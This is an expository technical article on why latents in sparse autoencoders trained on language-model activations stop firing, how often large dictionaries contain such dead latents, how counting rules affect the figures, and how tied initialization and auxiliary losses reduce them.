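# Causes and prevalence of dead latents in large sparse autoencoders

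## How a sparse autoencoder works and how a latent stops learning

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few separate parts. Its hidden units are called latents (many papers call them "features" or "neurons"), and the full set, called the dictionary, can contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions of them. Ideally each latent responds to one recognisable pattern in the input, but some latents are dead, which means they stay at zero on every token of a large sample, often 10 million tokens. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads at one step.

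The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer changes a little. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a channel called the residual stream. It starts as a vector that encodes the token. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which work on one token at a time, each add their output to the stream. The stream at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

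Individual neurons in such a network are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and gives each concept a direction in the space rather than its own neuron. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more concepts than that, directions overlap and a reading of one concept picks up interference from others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that superposition helps only if each concept is rare, so that few are present at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large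 language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons with mixed meanings can arise without it.

The sparse autoencoder is a way to look for those directions with little compute. It grew out of sparse dictionary learning, a technique neuroscientists applied to natural images in the 1990s. Conjecture's 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tried it on artificial data and a small language model. In autumn 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. used it to extract readable latents from language models.

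### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Take one token's activation vector $x$, with $d$ entries, and a dictionary of $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually several times $d$. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, later took as their baseline, latent $i$ first computes a pre-activation $p_i$ and then an activation $z_i$:

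$$p_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i, \qquad z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_i) = \max(0,\, p_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, and the dot product measures how far the input points along it. Each latent has its own encoder bias $b_i$, a single number, while all latents share the pre-encoder bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, a vector of $d$ numbers. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so a latent fires only when its pre-activation is above zero.

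The decoder then rebuilds the input from the latents that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it contributes when it is active. Training lowers a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly it pushes activations towards zero.

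Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents active on a token, small. But L0 changes in whole-number jumps and has slope zero everywhere in between, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. They use the L1 penalty instead because it has a usable slope. However, the penalty also causes shrinkage, in which latents that ought to be active have activations below the values that would reconstruct the input best. The penalty can also fall without any fewer latents being active. For example, halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding each decoder direction at length one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They instead multiply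 each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

Their encoder also differs in that it computes $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ without subtracting a shared bias from the input. The encoders of Cunningham and colleagues and of Conjecture do the same. This makes a large difference for a dead latent.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

According to Barez and colleagues, the ReLU version with an L1 penalty now serves mainly as a baseline. Its successors keep the encoder and decoder but change the rule for which latents fire.

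TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adopted, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty because $k$ directly fixes the number of active latents (32 is a common choice). Their code also applies a ReLU, but this hardly ever changes the result because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive.

A fixed $k$ gives a simple token as many latents as a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore introduce BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a training batch of $B$ tokens. In their GPT-2 and Gemma experiments, $k$ ranged from 16 to 64, and one trained dictionary used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace this selection with one global threshold so that a token's active latents don't depend on the other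 tokens in its batch. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest value kept.

JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold. In the version from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the activation equals $p_i$ when $p_i$ exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and zero otherwise, and the loss penalises L0 itself. This brings back the problem of the flat slope, because a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually changes nothing. *Jumping Ahead* uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true slope with an artificial one during training. The artificial slope is non-zero only when a pre-activation lands in a narrow window around the threshold, 0.001 wide in the paper's experiments.

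### Why an inactive latent gets no gradient

Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. For the ReLU version, the effect of a latent's activation on the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\, e \cdot d_i$$

If the missing part points strongly along $d_i$, this number is negative, and a larger $z_i$ would lower the loss. The chain rule carries it back to the latent's own parameters:

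$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2\, z_i\, e$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (\lambda - 2\, e \cdot d_i)\;\mathbf{1}[p_i > 0]\;(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = (\lambda - 2\, e \cdot d_i)\;\mathbf{1}[p_i > 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[p_i > 0]$ is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 for a negative one. When the latent is inactive, both $z_i$ and this slope are zero. All three gradients are then zero, because the decoder gradient has $z_i$ as a factor and the encoder gradients have the slope as a factor. The length-weighted penalty of Templeton and colleagues doesn't help, because its gradient on $d_i$ also contains the factor $z_i$.

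Latents are supposed to be inactive on almost all tokens, so getting no gradient from any one token is not a problem. A healthy latent gets its gradient from the few tokens where it fires. If a latent fires on no tokens, it gets no gradient and stops learning.

Suppose a latent's pre-activations range from −3 to −0.5 over the whole dataset. On the token at −0.5, suppose that adding the latent's direction would greatly improve the reconstruction, with $e \cdot d_i = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Then $\partial L / \partial z_i$ is −3.9, so increasing $z_i$ would reduce the loss. But the ReLU multiplies this gradient by zero. The same happens on every other token, so the average gradient over any batch is exactly zero, and another full pass through the data leaves the latent's weights unchanged. Being closer to firing at −0.5 than at −3 doesn't help, because the ReLU is equally flat at both. The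 ReLU also blocks the gradient from the L1 penalty, so the penalty doesn't push the pre-activations any lower.

A latent whose pre-activation reaches +0.2 on one token in a million can still learn, but slowly. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the size Bussmann and colleagues use, it gets a gradient about once every 244 batches.

The other activation rules change the condition but not the result. Under TopK the factor $\mathbf{1}[p_i > 0]$ becomes "latent $i$ is among the $k$ largest", and under JumpReLU it becomes "$p_i$ is above $\theta_i$". JumpReLU has a small exception, because a latent whose pre-activations come within 0.0005 below its threshold (half the width of the window) still passes a gradient to the threshold. That gradient lowers the threshold if activating the latent would reduce the reconstruction error by more than it would increase the penalty. Further below the threshold, the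 threshold gets no gradient. Under all the rules, a newly dead latent's parameters keep moving for some steps after their gradients stop, because Adam, the standard optimizer, uses a running average of past gradients.

### Three histories

Some latents are dead before the first training step. Encoder directions typically start out random, and biases often start at zero. If the activations all lie off to one side of the origin, a direction that points the other way gives a negative pre-activation on every token. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that most latents were dead before training for some protein models. Most of the damage was present from the start, although they had expected lopsided activations to damage the autoencoder gradually by corrupting the gradients.

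Other latents start alive and die during training. While a latent still fires, its own gradients move $w_i$ and $b_i$, and a large step or a long run of small ones can push its highest pre-activation below zero. After that, the latent gets no gradient to bring it back. Bricken and colleagues saw latents stop firing this way during training, and Gao and colleagues report that the share of dead latents grows in larger autoencoders. In Conjecture's toy experiments, where the true number of underlying features was known, dead latents almost never appeared as long as the dictionary had no more latents than the data had features. They appeared when the dictionary was too wide or the L1 coefficient too high. Simon and colleagues report that a large learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents even when every latent starts alive.

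Under TopK, a latent can also be dead while its pre-activations are positive. Suppose $k$ is 32 and a latent's pre-activations range from 0.2 to 1.5 depending on the input, but the 32nd largest pre-activation in the dictionary is above 2 on every token. The latent would be alive in a plain ReLU autoencoder, but TopK never selects it, so it never gets a gradient. This can be the case from the first step or start later in training. Simon and colleagues call such latents dead-by-TopK and the permanently negative ones dead-by-ReLU. A count of latents that never fire includes both kinds, though they recover in different ways.

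### What can bring a latent back

In the pre-activation, $w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i$, a dead latent's $w_i$ and $b_i$ are frozen, and $x$ comes from the language model, which the autoencoder's training does not change. Only $b_{\text{pre}}$ can still change. Its gradient comes from the reconstruction error and the latents that are currently firing, not from the dead one, so if a shift in this shared bias revives a dead latent, it does so as a side effect. In the example above, a shift that adds 0.6 to the latent's pre-activations moves their range to between −2.4 and +0.1. The latent then fires on the tokens where its pre-activation is highest, and its own gradients return. A shift of the same size in the other direction moves the range to between −3.6 and −1.1, which leaves the latent further from firing.

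Some encoders have no shared pre-encoder bias and compute only $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. Every parameter in a latent's pre-activation then belongs to that latent, so none of them gets a gradient when the latent is dead. Once Adam's remaining momentum has decayed, a pre-activation that is negative on the whole dataset will stay negative however long training runs. Conjecture's 2022 claim that a dead neuron "will always remain" dead was right for their architecture, but it is too strong for encoders with a pre-encoder bias.

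A latent that TopK passes over revives differently. Its pre-activations are already positive, so it starts to fire if the values of the latents ranked above it fall. Those latents are active and receive gradients, so their values change during training. Simon and colleagues separated the two routes to revival by freezing the shared bias for an entire run on artificial activations. The dead-by-TopK latents still revived within about 200,000 steps, much as they did in a normal run, while the dead-by-ReLU latents stayed dead to the end.

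The remaining option is to add a gradient that the ordinary loss doesn't supply. AuxK, the best-known auxiliary loss, trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the living ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that one such loss sends gradients directly to the encoder and decoder weights of the dead latents it selects and to the shared bias, which affects every latent's later pre-activations. But this loss uses only the positive part of each dead latent's pre-activation, so the latent stuck between −3 and −0.5 would get no direct gradient from it. Resampling, an older remedy, overwrites a dead latent's weights with new ones.

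### What dead latents cost

A dead latent uses nearly as much compute and memory as a live one. The encoder has to compute every pre-activation before it can tell which latents are active. Gao and colleagues found that in their optimised code, which skips inactive latents nearly everywhere else, this step took up much of the compute and the pre-activations took up much of the memory. Templeton and colleagues treat training compute as proportional to the number of latents, including dead ones, times the number of training steps. On GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, each latent also needs 1,536 encoder and decoder weights, and Adam stores two running averages for each weight.

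Losing latents hurts only if the dictionary needed them. In Conjecture's toy data, dictionaries up to eight times wider than the true number of features still recovered nearly all of the features, so some surplus latents could die with little harm. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, but Gao and colleagues measured substantially worse reconstruction when many latents were dead, which suggests that the loss matters there. Simon and colleagues calculate that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% of them dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The surviving latents may then each have to cover several concepts, which the autoencoder is meant to separate.

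## How dead latents are counted and how many large dictionaries contain

A published figure such as 65% dead means that 65% of the latents stayed at zero over a finite sample, since nobody can run a dictionary on every possible input. The figure depends on the sample's length and on the text in it. For example, a latent that activates only on Korean text will look dead on a sample of English.

### Counting rules

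Most researchers count dead latents after training. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted this rule from them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use the same number but credit it to Bricken and colleagues. *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team, gives the rule as 10 million samples, which is equivalent if each sample is one token's activation vector.

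Others keep a running count during training. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, and treated a latent as dead once it had not activated for 10 million training tokens. AuxK needs a running list of dead latents because it trains only those. With batches of 2,048 tokens, the window covers about 4,900 training steps, and the weights keep changing throughout. A latent that dies stays off the list until the whole window has passed, which is a fifth of a 50-million-token run. The two methods should nearly agree by the end of a long run. The last window of a 500-million-token run is only 2% of the training, and on Naihin and Stambler's schedule the learning rate is by then below a tenth of its peak, so the weights hardly move.

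Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use a third rule in *SynthSAEBench*. They generate artificial activations from a known list of features, train autoencoders on them, and count a latent as dead if it never fires over 1 million samples. That is a tenth of the usual length, but it is long enough for their data, as the arithmetic below shows.

### The chance of missing a rare latent

Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of all tokens, and treat the tokens as independent draws. The chance that it stays silent on one token is $1-p$, so the chance that it stays silent on all $N$ tokens of a sample is

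$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The product $pN$ is the average number of times the latent would fire in a sample of $N$ tokens. If a latent has a firing rate of 1 in 10 million, then $pN = 1$ for a sample of 10 million tokens, and the chance that it doesn't fire at all is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%.

| Firing rate | Missed in 1 million tokens | Missed in 10 million | Missed in 100 million |
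|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | practically never | practically never |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% | practically never |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a latent never fires over $N$ tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its firing rate is below about $3/N$, since $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. For the usual sample of 10 million tokens, that limit is 3 in 10 million. A latent firing at that rate would fire about 12,000 times in the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, and it would get a gradient each time. So a latent can be counted as dead while it is still slowly learning.

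The running window has the same weakness, repeated in every window. A 500-million-token run contains 50 consecutive windows of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in each one, so it is practically certain to be counted as dead at some point. AuxK may then train it along with the latents that really are dead.

The formula also underestimates the chance of missing a latent in text, because it treats tokens as independent. Wang and colleagues note that activations from the same document are often highly correlated. They cut their documents at 1,024 tokens, so 10 million tokens could come from fewer than 10,000 full-length documents. Suppose a latent for an obscure sport fires on 100 tokens in one document out of 20,000 and nowhere else. Its firing rate is about 5 in a million, and the formula gives a practically zero chance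 of missing it. But the sample contains on average only half a document about the sport, so the real chance is about 61%. For latents like this, the number of separate documents matters more than the number of tokens. Gao and colleagues use pieces of text only 64 tokens long, which can spread 10 million tokens over more than 150,000 pieces.

A short or clumpy sample can only inflate the count of dead latents, because it makes rare latents look dead.

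### Latents that are nearly dead

Researchers can use artificial data to check whether latents counted as dead should be firing. The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, and the rarest feature is meant to be present in about one sample in 2,000. A latent that faithfully tracked even this feature would fire about 500 times in a million samples, so a latent that never fires in that many samples is not tracking any of the features.

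Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each. With an L0 of 15, the lowest they tried, dead latents became more common in BatchTopK dictionaries and much more common in Matryoshka dictionaries, even though both kinds had an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full width. Many of the latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, but far less often than once per counting window. The researchers suggest that training had settled into a poor local minimum, a state that small changes to the weights can't improve.

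In this benchmark, a latent that fires once in several million samples is wasted, just like one that never fires, because no feature is that rare. Neither kind is surplus, since the data had four times as many features as the dictionary had latents. Dead latents almost never appeared under that condition in Conjecture's toy experiments, so Conjecture's result does not hold for every architecture and sparsity level. It does hold for Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which never had a dead latent in the benchmark. These autoencoders pick latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed.

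Nobody knows how rare the rarest concept in a language model is. A latent that fires once in 20 million tokens could be useless or a good detector of a rarely mentioned person. Researchers have to read the text on which it fires to find out which, because both kinds of latent can have the same firing count.

Counts of alive latents are no more consistent than counts of dead ones. Naihin and Stambler trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with 500 million tokens, and they list the dead fraction of their standard dictionary as 0.0%. When they compare its latents one by one with those of another dictionary, they count 64,450 as alive, which would make 1.7% dead. In the analysis where a language model judges how interpretable the latents are, this dictionary and two others of the same width each have between 17,300 and 18,700 alive latents, which would make more than 70%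 dead. Each analysis probably used its own sample or required a minimum number of firings. These choices may have been reasonable for their purposes, but a reader who took the last figure as a dead fraction would conclude that most of the dictionary is dead.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

The best-known figures come from the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024. They trained all three on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with an L1 penalty and an L0 below 300. The table shows the dead fractions they reported and the alive counts calculated from them. The last column assumes an L0 of exactly 300.

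| Latents | Dead | Alive | Average firings per latent in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 2,861 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 715 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | 89 |

The third dictionary is eight times as wide as the second and has 4.3 times as many alive latents. It has 29.4 million more latents in total, but only 9 million more alive ones. From the first dictionary to the second, the increase in alive latents was a little over half the increase in total latents.

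The number of alive latents grew as the width to the power 0.70, both from the smallest dictionary to the middle one and from the middle one to the largest. At that rate, doubling the width gives about 1.6 times as many alive latents. This suggests steady growth with no sudden break above a million latents, although the percentages seem to show one. Three dictionaries with rounded percentages are too few to establish a law.

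If firings were shared equally among latents, a sample of 10 million tokens would be long enough for nearly all 33.5 million latents to fire. At an L0 of 300, the sample would contain 3 billion firings, or about 89 per latent, and the chance of a latent staying silent would be $e^{-89}$, which is effectively zero. The true L0 is somewhere below 300, but even at an L0 of 30, each latent would fire about nine times on average, and the sample would miss about one latent in 7,000.

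Real firing rates are far from equal. A more realistic guess is that they follow Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies: the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the firing rates in the largest dictionary followed this law with an L0 of 300, the rarest latent would fire about five times in the sample, and roughly one latent in a thousand would not fire at all. With an L0 of 100, about 5% would not fire. Both figures are far below 65%, so either most of the silent latents really are dead, or the firing rates are much more unequal than Zipf's law predicts. A second count over 100 million tokens would largely settle this, because a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would almost certainly show up in it.

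The same arithmetic makes dead-latent counts harder to compare across widths. A fixed sample of 10 million tokens gives the average latent 32 times fewer chances to fire in the largest Sonnet dictionary than in the smallest, so the count is more likely to mislabel a working latent as dead in the largest. This may explain some of the rise from 2% to 65%, though the Zipf estimate suggests not much of it.

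The three runs differed in more than width. Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to choose the number of training steps that would minimize the largest dictionary's loss for a fixed amount of compute, and they picked learning rates from a sweep. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

### Other large dictionaries

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI soon showed that the share of dead latents could be much lower. Their dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million latents, and only 7% of them are dead by the same 10-million-token rule. That leaves about 15 million alive, more than in the largest Sonnet dictionary, which is about twice as wide. They credit tied initialization and AuxK for the low share. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their test dictionaries were dead.

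These measures may not explain the whole gap between 65% and 7%, because the two dictionaries also differ in the language model, the activation rule (ReLU with an L1 penalty versus TopK) and the layer. Templeton and colleagues worked at the middle of the network, and Gao and colleagues worked five sixths of the way through. Depth can matter a lot. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with an L0 of 32. They found that 61% of the latents were dead at layer 15, the middle of the network, compared with 1.4% at layer 23.

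In other models the middle layer also has the most dead latents, but by a smaller margin. Naihin and Stambler trained ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries without an auxiliary loss at three depths, roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. On Qwen3-8B, with 16,384 latents, 61%, 83% and 78% were dead. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 9,216 latents, 54%, 69% and 60% were dead. These runs were short, at 50 million tokens, so longer training might leave fewer dead latents. They still show that most latents can be dead in dictionaries with far fewer than a million.

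The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a training recipe that left less than 1% of latents dead, so few that the team stopped using its methods for reviving them. Anthropic also reports widths up to single-digit millions "without issues". But when Templeton and colleagues followed this recipe a month later, with the same L1 coefficient of 5, 35% of their dictionary's 4.2 million latents were dead.

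The two reports are consistent if the figure of under 1% describes smaller dictionaries. The bulletin doesn't give a width for that figure. Its tabulated results all come from dictionaries of 131,072 latents on models with one or four layers, and its remark about widths in the millions is in a passage about the loss, which kept falling as the dictionaries grew. The loss can fall while the dead fraction rises, as long as the number of alive latents also grows, as it did in the Sonnet dictionaries.

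The figures for the other large dictionaries are high. Google DeepMind trained a dictionary of 131,072 latents on GPT-2 XL, and most of its latents were dead. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of a million latents on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. With ordinary TopK training, 87% of the latents were dead. They reduced this to below 1% by changing the initialization and the optimizer.

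The activation rule can matter as much as the width. Naihin and Stambler compared two rules on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 80, 50 million training tokens and the same auxiliary loss. BatchTopK left 0.0% of the latents dead, while per-token TopK left 91.7% dead. An auxiliary loss therefore does not guarantee a low share of dead latents, and a figure reported only for "Qwen3-8B with 65,536 latents" means very little without the activation rule and other training details.

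Wang and colleagues counted the dead latents in LlamaScope, an open suite of dictionaries that covers the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents per dictionary and an L0 of 50. The dictionaries for attention outputs at every layer and for feed-forward outputs at the last two layers had the most dead latents. Naihin and Stambler mention Qwen-Scope, a suite that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026, but do not report its dead fraction.

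### Changing only the width

Isolating the effect of width requires holding the model, layer, training data and L0 fixed. Wang and colleagues did this at six places in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents at each of three L0 values, using a recipe with 800 million training tokens. Each table cell gives the percentage of dead latents at the three widths, from narrowest to widest.

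| Activations | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention output | 84.8 → 90.3 → 94.0 | 67.0 → 75.7 → 83.0 | 49.9 → 57.0 → 64.8 |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 1.6 → 6.7 → 17.1 | 0.02 → 0.06 → 0.15 | 0.00 → 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Layer 15 attention output | 68.7 → 79.9 → 87.2 | 41.7 → 54.7 → 67.4 | 15.1 → 25.6 → 37.1 |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 27.0 → 45.7 → 61.3 | 1.7 → 8.0 → 18.8 | 0.07 → 0.12 → 0.44 |
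| Layer 23 attention output | 58.5 → 70.5 → 78.8 | 41.6 → 56.7 → 67.1 | 21.9 → 39.0 → 52.7 |
| Layer 23 residual stream | 0.13 → 0.26 → 1.35 | 0.15 → 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.09 → 0.07 |

In 16 of the 18 cells, the widest dictionary has a larger dead fraction than the narrowest. The exceptions are the residual stream at layer 23 with an L0 of 64 or 128, where the dead fraction is tiny and falls slightly when the width quadruples. At an L0 of 64, it falls from 0.15% to 0.08%, though the number of dead latents rises from about 25 to about 52.

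The short sample does not explain these figures. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 32, the average latent fires about 4,900 times in 10 million tokens. A latent would have to fire less than a thousandth as often as that to have a real chance of being missed.

The number of alive latents gained by widening a dictionary varies greatly, and the relative rise in the dead fraction is not a reliable guide to it. For attention outputs at layer 7 and an L0 of 32, quadrupling the width raises the number of alive latents only from about 2,500 to about 3,900. Nearly all the new latents are dead, although the dead fraction rises only from 85% to 94%. For the residual stream at the same layer, quadrupling the width raises the number from about 16,100 to about 54,300, so most of the dictionary is still alive even though the dead fraction grows tenfold.

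The comparisons along each row of the table are more reliable than the individual percentages. Wang and colleagues report a second set of runs on the layer 15 attention outputs, also with 32,768 latents, in which 37% of the latents were dead at an L0 of 60 and 27% at an L0 of 70. These results suggest about 33% at an L0 of 64, but the figure in the table is 54.7%. Chance differences between runs can't explain the gap, because three runs at an L0 of 60 with different random seeds varied by only about half a percentage point. Some other setting presumably differed between the two sets.

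Naihin and Stambler made a similar comparison at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, with 50 million training tokens. They don't say how they counted dead latents. The auxiliary loss was evidently off, since the narrow dictionary's share of dead latents is close to the 78% they report for runs without that loss.

| Latents | L0 | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 16,000 | 80 | 77.4% | about 3,700 |
| about 49,000 | 80 | 89.4% | about 5,200 |
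| about 49,000 | 240 | 31.2% | about 33,800 |

Tripling the width at the same L0 raised the dead fraction, as in most of the Llama runs, and added only about 1,500 alive latents. Tripling L0 along with the width reduced the dead fraction to less than half that of the narrow dictionary.

The Llama table shows the same pattern when L0 doubles with dictionary width, from 32 in the narrowest dictionary to 64 in the middle one and 128 in the widest. The average firing rate stays at one token in 512 for each latent, and the dead fraction falls at all six places. For attention outputs at layer 7, it falls from 84.8% to 75.7% to 64.8%. For the residual stream at layer 15, it falls from 27.0% to 8.0% to 0.44%.

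In these experiments, the common claim that wider dictionaries have more dead latents holds only when L0 stays fixed as the width grows, which leaves each latent with a smaller share of the firings. Researchers usually keep L0 roughly fixed because a token with hundreds of active latents is harder to interpret. This was true of the Sonnet dictionaries, which had an L0 under 300 at every width.

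## Initialization of the encoder and decoder

Two sparse autoencoders with the same width and L0 can end up with very different numbers of dead latents if they start from different weights. Initialization sets the direction and length of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors, and the value of its encoder bias. A bad choice can leave a latent dead from the first step, or alive but helping the reconstruction so little that training soon makes it stop activating.

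### Why the two directions should match

If a latent's encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ are initialized as independent random draws, the tokens that activate the latent are initially unrelated to what it adds to the reconstruction. Tied initialization makes the two directions parallel at the start, but they can diverge during training.

The effect is easy to calculate for idealised activations. Suppose the activations centre on zero and follow a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction (the technical word is isotropic). Give both vectors length one and set all biases to zero. The latent then fires on the half of tokens where $w_i \cdot x$ is positive. Over those tokens, the input's average projection on the decoder direction is

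$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,d_i \cdot x \mid w_i \cdot x > 0\,\right] = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;(w_i \cdot d_i) \approx 0.80\,(w_i \cdot d_i)$$

With a tied start, the encoder direction $w_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$ are the same, so $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ and the input's average projection onto $d_i$ when the latent fires is 0.80. If the two directions are instead drawn independently at random, they are nearly perpendicular in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Their dot product is typically about 0.036 in size and is negative as often as positive, so the average projection is about zero. When such a latent fires, the input is no more likely than usual to contain the vector that the latent adds.

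Adding that vector makes the reconstruction worse. If only one latent is active, with activation $z$, it changes the squared error by $z^2 - 2z\,(d_i \cdot x)$. For a tied latent, $d_i \cdot x$ equals $z$, so the error falls by $z^2$, which averages 1 over the tokens where the latent fires. For an unmatched latent, the second term averages roughly zero, so the error rises by about 1 on average.

Gradient descent therefore reduces the unmatched latent's activation. The gradient on this activation, $\lambda - 2\,e \cdot d_i$, averages $\lambda + 1.6$, compared with $\lambda$ for the tied latent. The average gradient on the decoder direction is $d_i - w_i$, so each step also turns the decoder towards the encoder. If the decoder turns far enough before the activations reach zero, the latent keeps firing and ends up much like a tied one. Otherwise, the latent stops firing and its encoder and decoder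 vectors stop changing.

The contrast between tied and unmatched latents is larger under TopK, which keeps only the $k$ highest pre-activations on each token. With 2 million latents and a $k$ of 32, that is the top 0.0015%. Under the same idealised assumptions, the average projection over the tokens where a latent fires is about 4.4 for a tied latent. For an unmatched latent, it is typically about 0.16 in size, with a random sign. TopK has no L1 penalty to silence latents, but an unmatched latent can still drop out of the top 32 if its pre-activations fall.

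### OpenAI's ablation

Gao and colleagues ran an ablation on GPT-2 small, training autoencoders with tied initialization, AuxK, both, or neither. Each autoencoder had 2 million latents and a $k$ of 32. Their figure of up to 90% dead latents comes from the runs with neither. With either one or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. They credit most of the reduction to the combination of the two.

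The early spike in dead latents may partly come from the counting rule, which treats a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in the last 10 million tokens. At the batch size used for most experiments, 131,072 tokens, this window lasts about 76 steps. When the first window ends, all the latents that have never activated enter the count at once.

The later fall means that some dead latents revived. A tied start only sets the initial weights, so without AuxK these latents must have revived through changes in the shared bias or in the latents ranked above them. The calculation above suggests why a tied start would help them stay alive. A tied latent that TopK has never selected still has matching vectors, so it improves the reconstruction as soon as it is selected. An unmatched latent makes the reconstruction worse, so gradient descent reduces its activation again.

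The tied start also substantially improved reconstruction in a smaller dictionary of about 128,000 latents. It has since become common. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* initializes the encoder randomly, copies it into the decoder, and rescales each decoder vector to length one. In October 2025, Anthropic described a variant that builds both the encoder and decoder vectors from noisy copies of real activations. In a dictionary of 524,000 latents, this variant lowered L0 by about 17% and reconstruction error by about 4%, but Anthropic did not report what fraction of latents were dead.

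Tying makes less sense for a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. The encoder directions are in the input space and the decoder directions are in the output space, so there is no reason for them to be parallel. In its January 2025 recipe, Anthropic draws the encoder independently at random in such cases. The starting weights can still affect a transcoder after training. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that some transcoder latents closely match a single neuron of the original block, while the rest stay close to their random starting weights.

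### Keeping the directions aligned during training

A latent's encoder and decoder directions can diverge during training even if they are tied at initialization. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, a replication of 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues, reports that trained encoder and decoder directions were only moderately similar. No latents were dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of them fired.

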